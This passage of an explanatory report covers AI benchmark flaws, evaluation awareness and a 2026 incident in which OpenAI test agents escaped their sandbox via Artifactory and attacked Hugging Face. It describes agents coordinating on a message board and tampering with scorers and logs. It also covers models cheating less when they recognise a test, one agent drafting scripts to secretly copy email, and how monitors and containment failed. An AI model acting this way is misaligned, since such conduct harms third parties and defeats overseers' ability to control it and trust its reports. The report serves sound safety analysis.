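The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested, so Zscaler did not establish that any real agent had paid. Its research director suspected that the attackers asked for only $1 to $5 to stay within agents' spending limits. A cap protects each user from a large loss, but an attacker can still collect small sums from many people. The 22 models that refused faced a fixed attack, and some might fail against a site whose owner kept changing the text. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for injection attacks on AI agents.

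## Tests that stay in use after they are shown faulty

Fixed sets of attacks made defences against prompt injection look much stronger than they were. AI developers use fixed tests for many other purposes, including deciding which safeguards a new model needs. People often keep using a test after someone has shown that its scores are misleading.

### How a benchmark fails

Once a benchmark is public, it is hard to keep its questions out of models' training data, so a high score may reflect memory more than skill. In *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), one benchmark developer says that a test question is valid only until its author shares it with someone.

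The scoring can also be wrong, because an answer key may contain mistakes or an automatic check may reject a correct answer or accept an incomplete one. A benchmark is saturated when nearly every model scores close to the maximum, and it then no longer shows which model is better.

Some benchmarks measure something other than what their names suggest. Many safety benchmarks count how often a model refuses harmful requests, which is only indirectly related to the harm the model does in use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that halving a model's toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm. An agent may also get a high score without doing the task. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which agents encouraged to cheat could exploit every task in several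 well-known benchmarks. One method was to rewrite the test results through a configuration file.

Computer security researchers compared intrusion-detection programs, which watch network traffic for signs of an attack, on shared datasets of recorded traffic. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, some of these datasets were obsolete within two years of release but remained in wide use for more than a decade. (They date the datasets to the early 1990s, though the study they cite examined one from 1999.) Researchers probably kept using them partly because they could compare a new program's score with those of other programs. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect the same to happen with current tests of AI agents, such as CyberGym, a set of 1,507 known software flaws. As developers fix those flaws and publish the details, later models will learn the answers in training.

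### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. Each task is a problem that someone reported in one of 12 open-source projects and a programmer later fixed. The model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and writes its own fix. The fix must pass tests that the model isn't shown. Some check that the problem is gone, and others check that everything else still works.

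OpenAI found that the original SWE-bench tests rejected many correct fixes. It had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Developers soon began to report scores on it routinely when they released new models. OpenAI also tracks coding ability under its safety framework, so errors in the scores could affect safety decisions as well as marketing.

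Even after the review, Verified rejected some correct solutions, which other people documented. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures came from the models or the test. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

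At least 59.4% of these problems, or 82, had serious flaws:

- In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests loaded a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the task.
- In 26, the tests checked for features that the task did not mention. The original programmer had fixed three problems at once in one case, and the task described only one of them.
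- The other 7 had miscellaneous flaws.

OpenAI also found contamination. Its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting that the task did not ask for. The model's chain of thought included the setting and roughly which version of the software had introduced it, details that appear in the release notes.

To see whether other models had the same advantage, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three of them, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. GPT-5 had the answers and could change its approach as it went. A second model checked that GPT-5 had not revealed too much of the answer. All three models reproduced the original fix or the wording of the task for some problems, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number. This is strong evidence that each had been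 trained on some of the benchmark. But OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so it is unclear how much of any model's score came from memory.

On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It advised other developers to stop too and to use a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but anyone could still download and run Verified.

### Five months of SWE-bench Pro

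The company Scale AI designed Pro to be harder and more realistic than Verified. Pro has 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while Verified has 500 in one. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, also switched its public dashboard from Verified to Pro, as it explains in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

The day after OpenAI's announcement, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, urged developers not to switch to Pro. Its author had audited 100 randomly chosen tasks with the help of Anthropic's Claude. Many tests barely checked the feature the model was supposed to build. One task asked for a way to register on a website without an email address, but both of its tests supplied one. In another, the tests came from a version of the software that contained a bug, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. A reader who later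 audited the whole set estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, and said that Pro's maintainers had not replied to a report of the problem.

In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of Pro's tasks are broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. In one review of these, AI agents ran the tests and inspected the code, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). In a second review, five software engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken (34.1%). Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the true number could be higher.

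By then, the best score on Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped Pro. The company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

OpenAI could have learned much of this before it recommended Pro. A random sample of 100 tasks is enough to reveal a problem of this size, because if 30% of all tasks are broken, the sample will contain between 21 and 39 broken ones about 95% of the time. OpenAI had just spent a great deal of expert time finding the same kinds of flaw in Verified, whose tasks, like Pro's, came from the history of real software projects. Like the websites that switched to RC4 to avoid the BEAST attack, OpenAI left a practice with known faults for one that fewer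 people had examined.

To its credit, OpenAI published the audit and retracted its advice within about five months. It also published evidence that its own models had memorised parts of Verified.

### The highest honest score

A flawed benchmark has a maximum score that a model can reach without luck or inside knowledge. If a fraction f of the tasks reject correct solutions, and an honest model passes a fraction g of those anyway, by guessing what the tests want, then the highest honest score is

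1 − f + f·g

The table assumes that g is zero, so that every flawed task is impossible.

| Benchmark and review | Flawed tasks | Highest honest score | Best score reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, engineers | 82 of 500 (16.4%) | 83.6% | 80.9% |
| Pro, agents and a researcher | 200 of 731 (27.4%) | 72.6% | 80.3% |
| Pro, engineers | 249 of 731 (34.1%) | 65.9% | 80.3% |

Faulty problems make up 16.4% of Verified. OpenAI reported a much higher share, 59.4%, but it audited only problems that o3 often failed, so its figure does not apply to all 500. Even so, the best model was within three points of the ceiling, so further gains on Verified would soon have had to come from guessing or memory.

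The best score on Pro was well above the ceiling. An honest model could not have scored that high if every broken task were impossible. Some broken tests are too easy, which explains part of the gap. The engineers thought this was the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks. Counting those as passable leaves 180 tasks that would be expected to reject correct work, and raises the ceiling to 75.4%. A model that scored 80.3% must still have passed at least 36 of the 180. It may have guessed what the tests required or copied or remembered the original fixes, or the engineers may have been too strict in judging some tasks broken.

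Flawed problems can also cause models to be ranked in the wrong order. Suppose one model solves 90% of the sound problems on Verified and none of the 82 flawed ones. A weaker model solves 85% of the sound problems but has memorized the answers to half of the flawed ones. The better model scores 75.2% and the weaker one 79.3%. A buyer comparing the scores would choose the weaker model, and a developer could conclude that its training had made a model more capable when it had only exposed the model to the answers.

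A benchmark's owner can also repair it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, did this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A repair lets people keep using the expensive problems that were sound, but scores from before and after the repair are not comparable unless someone reruns the older models. Repair also depends on an owner willing to pay for the work.

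### Safety benchmarks and their upkeep

Coding benchmarks define success fairly clearly, but safety is harder to define. In January 2026, Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 benchmarks meant to measure it. They classified each one by the risks it covered, how it turned results into numbers and how it connected those numbers to real harm.

Most of the 210 (170, or 81%) tested only for known risks with prepared questions, such as a fixed list of requests for dangerous information. Only two looked for unforeseen kinds of behaviour, and only 72 stated which risks they left out. In 166 (79%), the main or only result was the share of answers that passed or failed, which counts a rude remark and instructions for a weapon as equal failures. Thirty-six distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a good reason for the levels they chose.

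Yu and colleagues propose weighting each failure rate by how often people make that type of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests

They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. It refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content, so by the usual measure it failed about seven times as often on sexual content. But in a collection of real chats, 0.05% of requests were about self-harm and 5.93% were for sexual content. By the formula, about 1 in 90,000 of all requests would be an unrefused request about self-harm, and about 1 in 110 would be an unrefused request for sexual content, a difference of about 800 times. Their table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which does not follow from the formula. The calculation still ignores severity, and one answer about self-harm may matter far more than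 many about sex.

The review recommends checking for contamination and keeping track of how long a benchmark remains valid. Benchmark developers would have to do this work, and between November 2025 and January 2026 Li and colleagues interviewed five who build safety benchmarks in companies and universities, for about an hour each. All five knew that benchmarks go out of date, but only one regularly updated his, and he estimated an expiry date for each dataset he published. The other four had not changed their benchmarks since publication and did not plan to.

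The developers said that updates took too much time and money and brought them little in return. One had planned to maintain his benchmark but lost the incentive because he never found out whether anyone used it. The developers in industry based their own safety decisions on internal tests, attempts to break the system and records of what users did, all of which they kept updating. They did not use published benchmarks for these decisions, and one suspected that companies published safety benchmarks partly for publicity.

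Five people recruited through the researchers' contacts and social media can't represent the whole field, but their explanation is plausible because it resembles the explanation for the other insecure practices that persist. The developer of a benchmark has to maintain it, while the benefit goes to people who rely on the scores and whom the developer may never meet.

### Models that recognise a test

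A safety test can also mislead because the model detects that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will look safer than it is.

In 2025 researchers from the MATS training programme and Apollo Research, which tests AI models, measured how well nine models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 1,000 records of chats and agent tasks, half of them from tests. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports that the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Some models identified particular benchmarks by name, including SWE-bench. But the models guessed "test" too often. The researchers had also asked them to decide, and a model that can spot a test when asked may not think about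 it otherwise.

Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within months. In documentation quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had.

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use (details in Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026). The test checked whether an agent respects a warning it encounters while working, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.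 All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, they mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The model's belief about the test's purpose mattered most. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, presumably because they took the real warning for a trick and ignored it. Hsu and Arnesen then tested this experimentally. Telling models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the right or wrong purpose moved their results strongly in opposite directions. This experiment is better evidence of cause than the comparison with real use, where the situations matched only roughly.

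A small test of an Anthropic model found a change in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, since the work took a couple of days and the comparison used one artificial task. The results may also conflict less with the OpenAI experiment than they first appear to, because mentioning a benchmark of behaviour gives the model a hint about the test's purpose.

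These figures can show how large the error might be. If a model cheats at rate u in real use and at rate t when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share a of the test runs, the test will report

a·t + (1 − a)·u

If u is 34%, t is 7% and a is a hypothetical 70%, the test reports about 15%, less than half the real rate. A developer who knew a could correct for this, but models can recognise a test without mentioning it. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may do so more consistently than researchers believe. The company also warns that a model might deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

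Developers still rely on these tests. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) lists fixed tests as one of three methods, alongside monitoring models during training and use, and audits that search for bad behaviour. Infobae reports that OpenAI keeps the fixed tests to compare models and notice when one gets worse. This is reasonable if evaluation awareness stays the same from one model to the next, but OpenAI says it rises with each generation. A new model's better score may therefore mean only that it recognises the test more often.

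Both companies have changed their methods. OpenAI has started tracking the difference between test results and real use, and it runs simulations based on anonymised real conversations. Models can sometimes detect these simulations too, when a simulated tool gives inconsistent answers. OpenAI's audits, which give AI agents plenty of computing power to search for faults, have caught models using other people's credentials and fabricating records. Anthropic now builds some tests from transcripts of real work inside the company. OpenAI has also agreed to let outsiders examine its tests. In November 2026, the research group Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks at the company, reviewing how well its internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour.

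### Who can retire a benchmark

Browser makers could enforce their decision to drop SHA-1 by making their browsers reject it. Nobody can block a benchmark this way. Its creator can stop recommending it, but developers can still run the tasks and publish their scores, and readers can still quote them. The closest equivalent is for a ranking site to remove the test, as Artificial Analysis did with Pro, but developers can ignore the removal if their customers still ask for the score.

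A dataset may stay in use even after its creators withdraw it completely. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021), Peng, Mathur and Narayanan examined almost 1,000 papers that cited three image datasets used in face and person recognition. The creators of two of these datasets, MS-Celeb-1M and DukeMTMC, had taken them down in 2019 after criticism over privacy. Researchers kept using both because copies and derived datasets were still available. The objection to these datasets was mainly ethical, but a benchmark with wrong answers can stay in use in the same way.

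Li and colleagues found no agreed rules for when to revise or retire a benchmark. They contrast this with software, where users can learn from version numbers and deprecation notices that a package is out of date. They want companies and universities to agree on conditions that would trigger an update or retirement, such as saturation or a growing difference between the test questions and what real users ask. They also suggest that a body such as NIST could track which benchmarks people use, to give developers more reason to maintain them.

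A simple rule of this type could mark a benchmark as deprecated when the share of its tasks known to be flawed is larger than the score differences people use it to measure. On Verified, at least 16.4% of the problems were flawed and scores had risen only 6 points in six months, so the audit would have triggered the rule immediately. But someone would still have had to pay for the audit, and a deprecation notice only discourages use unless ranking sites, journals or customers agree to reject scores from deprecated tests.

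Test makers could reduce the need for such decisions by planning for a benchmark to expire. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest keeping a stable set of security tasks for comparisons over time and regularly adding tasks based on recently discovered flaws. They also suggest hiding random markers where an agent has no reason to look unless it is cheating, and distrusting the score of any agent that reproduces one.

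OpenAI recommends that experts write new tasks and keep them private, which makes contamination much less likely. Keeping tasks private also makes outside audits harder. The LessWrong author could check 100 of Pro's tasks within a day of OpenAI's announcement because they were public, and a private benchmark with the same faults might have stayed in use longer.

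## AI agents that broke out of their test environments in 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, agents stuck on impossible tasks left their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing website. Faulty benchmark tasks usually just make a developer's scores inaccurate, but these contributed to a break-in. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The company later published a dated account of these signs, so outsiders can compare what its staff knew with what they did.

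### Why OpenAI relied on the sandbox

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit a particular weakness in a program and prove it by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company ran the test without its classifiers, the filters that block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most a model could do. With the filters on, a dangerous model might score badly and look safe.

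This argument applies only to safeguards that lower the score. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company already monitored many training runs and most internal coding work with programs that read agents' chains of thought for signs of misconduct. It did not run these programs on these tests. A monitor that only reads does not change the score, so the need for an accurate measurement cannot explain why OpenAI did not use one here.

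The agents also lacked the standing instructions that OpenAI's products include, which tell a model to stay within bounds. In experiments after the incident, adding ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software reduced the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in some cases. Such instructions might lower the test score a little, but OpenAI could have run the test with and without them.

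Containment therefore depended mostly on the sandbox, which had no direct internet connection. But agents had to install software packages, which OpenAI supplied through Artifactory, a package store it ran on its own computers. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet, which gave the agents an indirect connection to the outside. Many agents also used Artifactory with the same login, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart.

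The number of agents made a small gap more dangerous because many small chances add up, as they do with repeated prompt injection attempts. If each of a hypothetical 20,000 agents had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed is 86%. On average, two would escape if the agents were isolated from each other, but many more could follow if one could leave instructions for the others.

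### Signals in May and June

In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release. Some training tasks depended on files the agents could not reach. On 8 May, an agent with one of these tasks tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file behind. On 12 May, another agent left a note in Artifactory asking whether anyone had a file it needed. By the next day, other agents were finding notes like this and adding their own, creating what OpenAI calls a message board.

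By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. On the same day, agents in a different experiment, which had limited internet access, used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to create a repository on the site. About six weeks later, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI found no evidence that the repository incident was connected to this attack.

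Around that time, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say which team this was or whom it told. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

The delay left a gap open and probably also allowed training to reinforce tampering. Training rewarded agents for finishing tasks, sometimes even when they had tampered with the surrounding system to do so. In one case, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site had no setting for this. The agent took control of the computer, changed the time and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that had contributed to the main model in the July attack. It found that as training went on, this kind of probing had become more common and agents had begun to share more information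 through unauthorised channels.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator access to Artifactory. A security tool raised an alert the next day because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to the ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped, and it continued.

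OpenAI gives no reason for this advice. Security alarms are less surprising during a hacking test, and the responders may have thought the agents were just doing what the test asked. But by then the agents were attacking the system that ran the test, not the program they were supposed to attack.

### The outage and the repair

The agents used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. This time responders found the unauthorised administrator account and other signs of a serious compromise. They took Artifactory offline on 5 July, rebuilt it, withdrew the shared login and blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator access. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July. The tests resumed on 7 July.

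The repair of the software flaw was very fast, but the setup behind the problem stayed the same. Agents with reduced safeguards still shared a service that could reach the internet, and no program was monitoring their reasoning. This is the problem Anderson identified with fixing bugs one at a time, since an attacker needs only one that the defender has missed. Less than two days after the rebuilt Artifactory came online, agents had found another way to the internet.

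OpenAI reports that during the July repair, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. Yet another team had seen agents using it in May, and responders had identified it on 27 June. This information had not reached the people deciding whether the tests could resume. As with the people described earlier who recognised a danger but could not act on it, the remedy is a rule about who must be told of such findings and who can stop the work.

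### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents set up a new message board on 8 July. Three outside researchers later investigated what happened on it: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that roughly 1,200 agents used the board up to 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never joined. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

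Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, played a smaller part.

Impossible tasks were a major cause. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and ExploitGym's creators had already said that some tasks might have no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one (0.93/198 divided by 0.07/700).

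Within hours, the agents worked out how to produce the flags. But they had read in the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer also checked whether an agent had used the intended weakness. They began looking for ways to deceive or alter the scorer, which led to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had.

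OpenAI's technical report describes the agents mainly as searching for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mostly to learn how the scorer worked. If they are right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the motive. Under either explanation, the agents would have had less reason to cheat if they could have reported a task as broken without being penalized.

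On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face login tokens in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Over the next three days, agents ran commands on 41 of the company's servers, copied four private code repositories and collected passwords and keys for other systems. They gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers less than 13 hours after running a command on one server.

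Many agents wrote plainly in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent stopped for this reason, then continued when another agent posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. It obeyed the message much as an agent obeys a prompt injection. A few agents refused to take part. All of this was in text that a monitor could have read.

### Who discovered it

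Hugging Face discovered the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its data was safe.

On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity involving Artifactory's accounts, set off by agents that were attacking OpenAI's own network. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs five and a half hours after the alert. The next day its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its own agents were probably responsible and disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

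| Date | Who knew | What OpenAI did | What it did not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team | Its account mentions no response | Block the agents' message board |
| 27 June | Responders and on-call staff | Traced the alert to ExploitGym | Stop the run |
| 5–7 July | Responders and their leaders, though the leaders did not know about the message board | Rebuilt Artifactory and reported a flaw to its maker | Monitor the agents' reasoning before resuming |
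| 17 July | Hugging Face and the public knew of an attack | Asked whether its own data was affected | Connect the attack with its own tests |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI's security staff, then Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and identified its agents' role | — |

OpenAI's agents first obtained secret data from Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, so OpenAI took more than eight days to notice anything and nine to make the connection. It might have taken longer without the attack on its own network. Hugging Face would probably have traced the agents eventually, since it had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its investigation.

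### What outsiders could verify

OpenAI's first announcement left out much of this. On 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). Two days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency". ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he asked OpenAI for full details and $100 million worth of computing to build defences. The second request would have made OpenAI bear some of the cost of a weak practice it had chosen.

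OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement, and the outside investigators published theirs the same day. OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the investigators' is 91, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which they valued at about $400,000. They examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the original reasoning, and most of the messages from the board. This was too much for three people to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. They write that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say so.

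The outside investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident or the earlier events in training. Its report is therefore good evidence of how the agents behaved during the attack, but it cannot confirm what OpenAI's staff knew in May or why they let the run continue on 27 June. OpenAI's own account is the only evidence on those points. That account is unflattering, so OpenAI probably did not invent the signals it describes, but it may have left others out.

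The investigators also admitted a conflict of interest. They knew that harsh criticism might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate future incidents, and this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, though they stand by their conclusions. On the forum LessWrong, one commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* said it reminded them of an earlier OpenAI inquiry they considered a cover-up. Another replied that OpenAI had twice let the investigators return for more data.

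The two reports also differ on whether the agents falsified records. OpenAI found that agents tried to alter the logs of their actions but that none of the attempts it saw affected what its graders and monitors received. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small successful falsifications, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run. The reports may have examined different records. If monitors can receive false records, a developer needs a second source, such as network logs.

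### Incidents at Anthropic and Meta

Other developers soon reported similar failures. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, some of them as early as April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Infosecurity Magazine reported in early August that Meta had also disclosed an incident.

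Anthropic and OpenAI both gave agents hacking tasks in test environments from which the agents could reach the real internet. Anthropic's agents could do so because the company had set up its tests wrongly, which a check of the settings might have revealed, while OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. Checking for setup mistakes before a test doesn't protect against unknown flaws, so companies also need other barriers that still work when one fails.

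Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew who was responsible. Anthropic disclosed its incidents nine days after OpenAI's first announcement and about three months after the earliest tests. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the attack on Hugging Face as setting off a wave of such admissions. This suggests that one public failure led other companies to report events that might otherwise have stayed unknown, or to search old records for them. The number of incidents disclosed in the summer of 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how many happened then.

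Anthropic also halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

### Pauses and new controls at OpenAI

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and stopped all use of the research model behind most of the attack on 25 July. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) reports that the company then paused some frontier work in which models could run code or reach the internet, and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. On 7 August, it had also paused internal work on Astra, a model it was preparing for release. The large run was still on hold on 26 August, when OpenAI published its technical report.

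Tests had also indicated that Astra might reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, which OpenAI gives as a separate reason for stricter controls. The company might therefore have paused some of the work even if Hugging Face had never been attacked.

The new controls changed the practice that had failed in July:

- Isolation: high-risk code from models has to run inside separate virtual machines, with one set of network limits around the sandbox and an independent set around the larger system.
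- Monitoring: OpenAI requires a program to read the reasoning in all training and tests that involve tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra-class models, the rule covers every use with tools.
- Response: OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the work if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

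Under the last rule, a serious alert stops the work unless someone can show that it is harmless. This reverses the burden of proof from 27 June, when the run continued because the staff saw no need to stop it. NASA made a similar mistake before the Challenger launch, when it expected engineers to prove that launching was unsafe.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because OpenAI had improved the monitor's ability to recognise the exact behaviour seen in this incident. The monitor might do worse on a new kind of misconduct. It also works only while models write out their reasoning honestly, which depends partly on how developers treat that reasoning in training.

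Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI wrote that it was spending significantly more computing power on monitoring and that its safety work as a whole had delayed frontier research at significant cost. The outside investigation's $400,000 of model use works out to about $300 for each of its 1,300 transcripts. That is a very rough estimate of what close reading costs, since the total includes other experiments, and a routine monitor would need far less analysis.

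In November OpenAI announced a central system for stopping research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an identification number, and the software that produces the model's output checks whether that job may continue. If the central system fails, the software refuses all requests. Researchers can't forget to include the stopping mechanism, because they don't have to build it into their own code.

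The 35 seconds cover only the shutdown itself. Before that, the August rules allow staff up to an hour for notification and review. An hour can be too long. In July, the agents shared Hugging Face's secret credentials on their board 26 minutes after first extracting them. Monitoring programs can now send a stop order to Control Room themselves, which could remove most of the delay. But stopping jobs automatically will also stop some harmless ones, and researchers may then push to make the programs less sensitive.

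OpenAI also requires every research job that involves agents to have an approved safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the job is safe enough to go ahead. Before July, researchers could rely on the sandbox without having to justify that choice. A safety case might have exposed the shared login and Artifactory's internet connection, if the reviewers had known enough about the system to ask about them. But if reviewers approve safety cases as a formality, the requirement could become like NASA's flight reviews, in which the agency recorded a growing risk and accepted it each time.

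### Whether the controls held

On 20 September a model in training got past the new network barriers. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model used a mistake in the settings for DNS, the internet's directory of names, to gain limited internet access. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the model contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI's monitor detected it. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. It resumed on 1 October with the models disconnected from the internet.

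The isolation introduced after July had therefore failed within about two months, but the monitoring had worked. OpenAI was also much more cautious than on 27 June, when agents had administrator access to an internal service and staff let a single test continue. In September, it stopped work on all its strongest models after one model got limited internet access.

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do in internal tests. Shelving it would have cost OpenAI more than pausing a research model, since customers could have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra.

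On 23 October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described the company's new offline training environment. OpenAI had used its strongest models to attack the environment, and they found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks. These were the same three kinds of failure as in July. Finding them in a deliberate exercise is much better than finding them through an attack on another company, and regular exercises of this kind amount to a new practice. But the findings suggest that more gaps remain. In September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) had reported that researchers thought better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

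OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes several layers of protection, from sandboxes during research to monitoring after release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use of models with tools and accepts that isolated environments alone could not contain its most capable models. Isolation protects less once employees start using a model in their work, because they may connect it to the internet and to the company's messages and code. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on monitoring and on the model's training.

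In the weeks before that account, Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports, an OpenAI agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not certain, that the behaviour came from a security measure, training the model to resist prompt injection. OpenAI made the event public although nobody was harmed, which it had not done with the signals in May and June.

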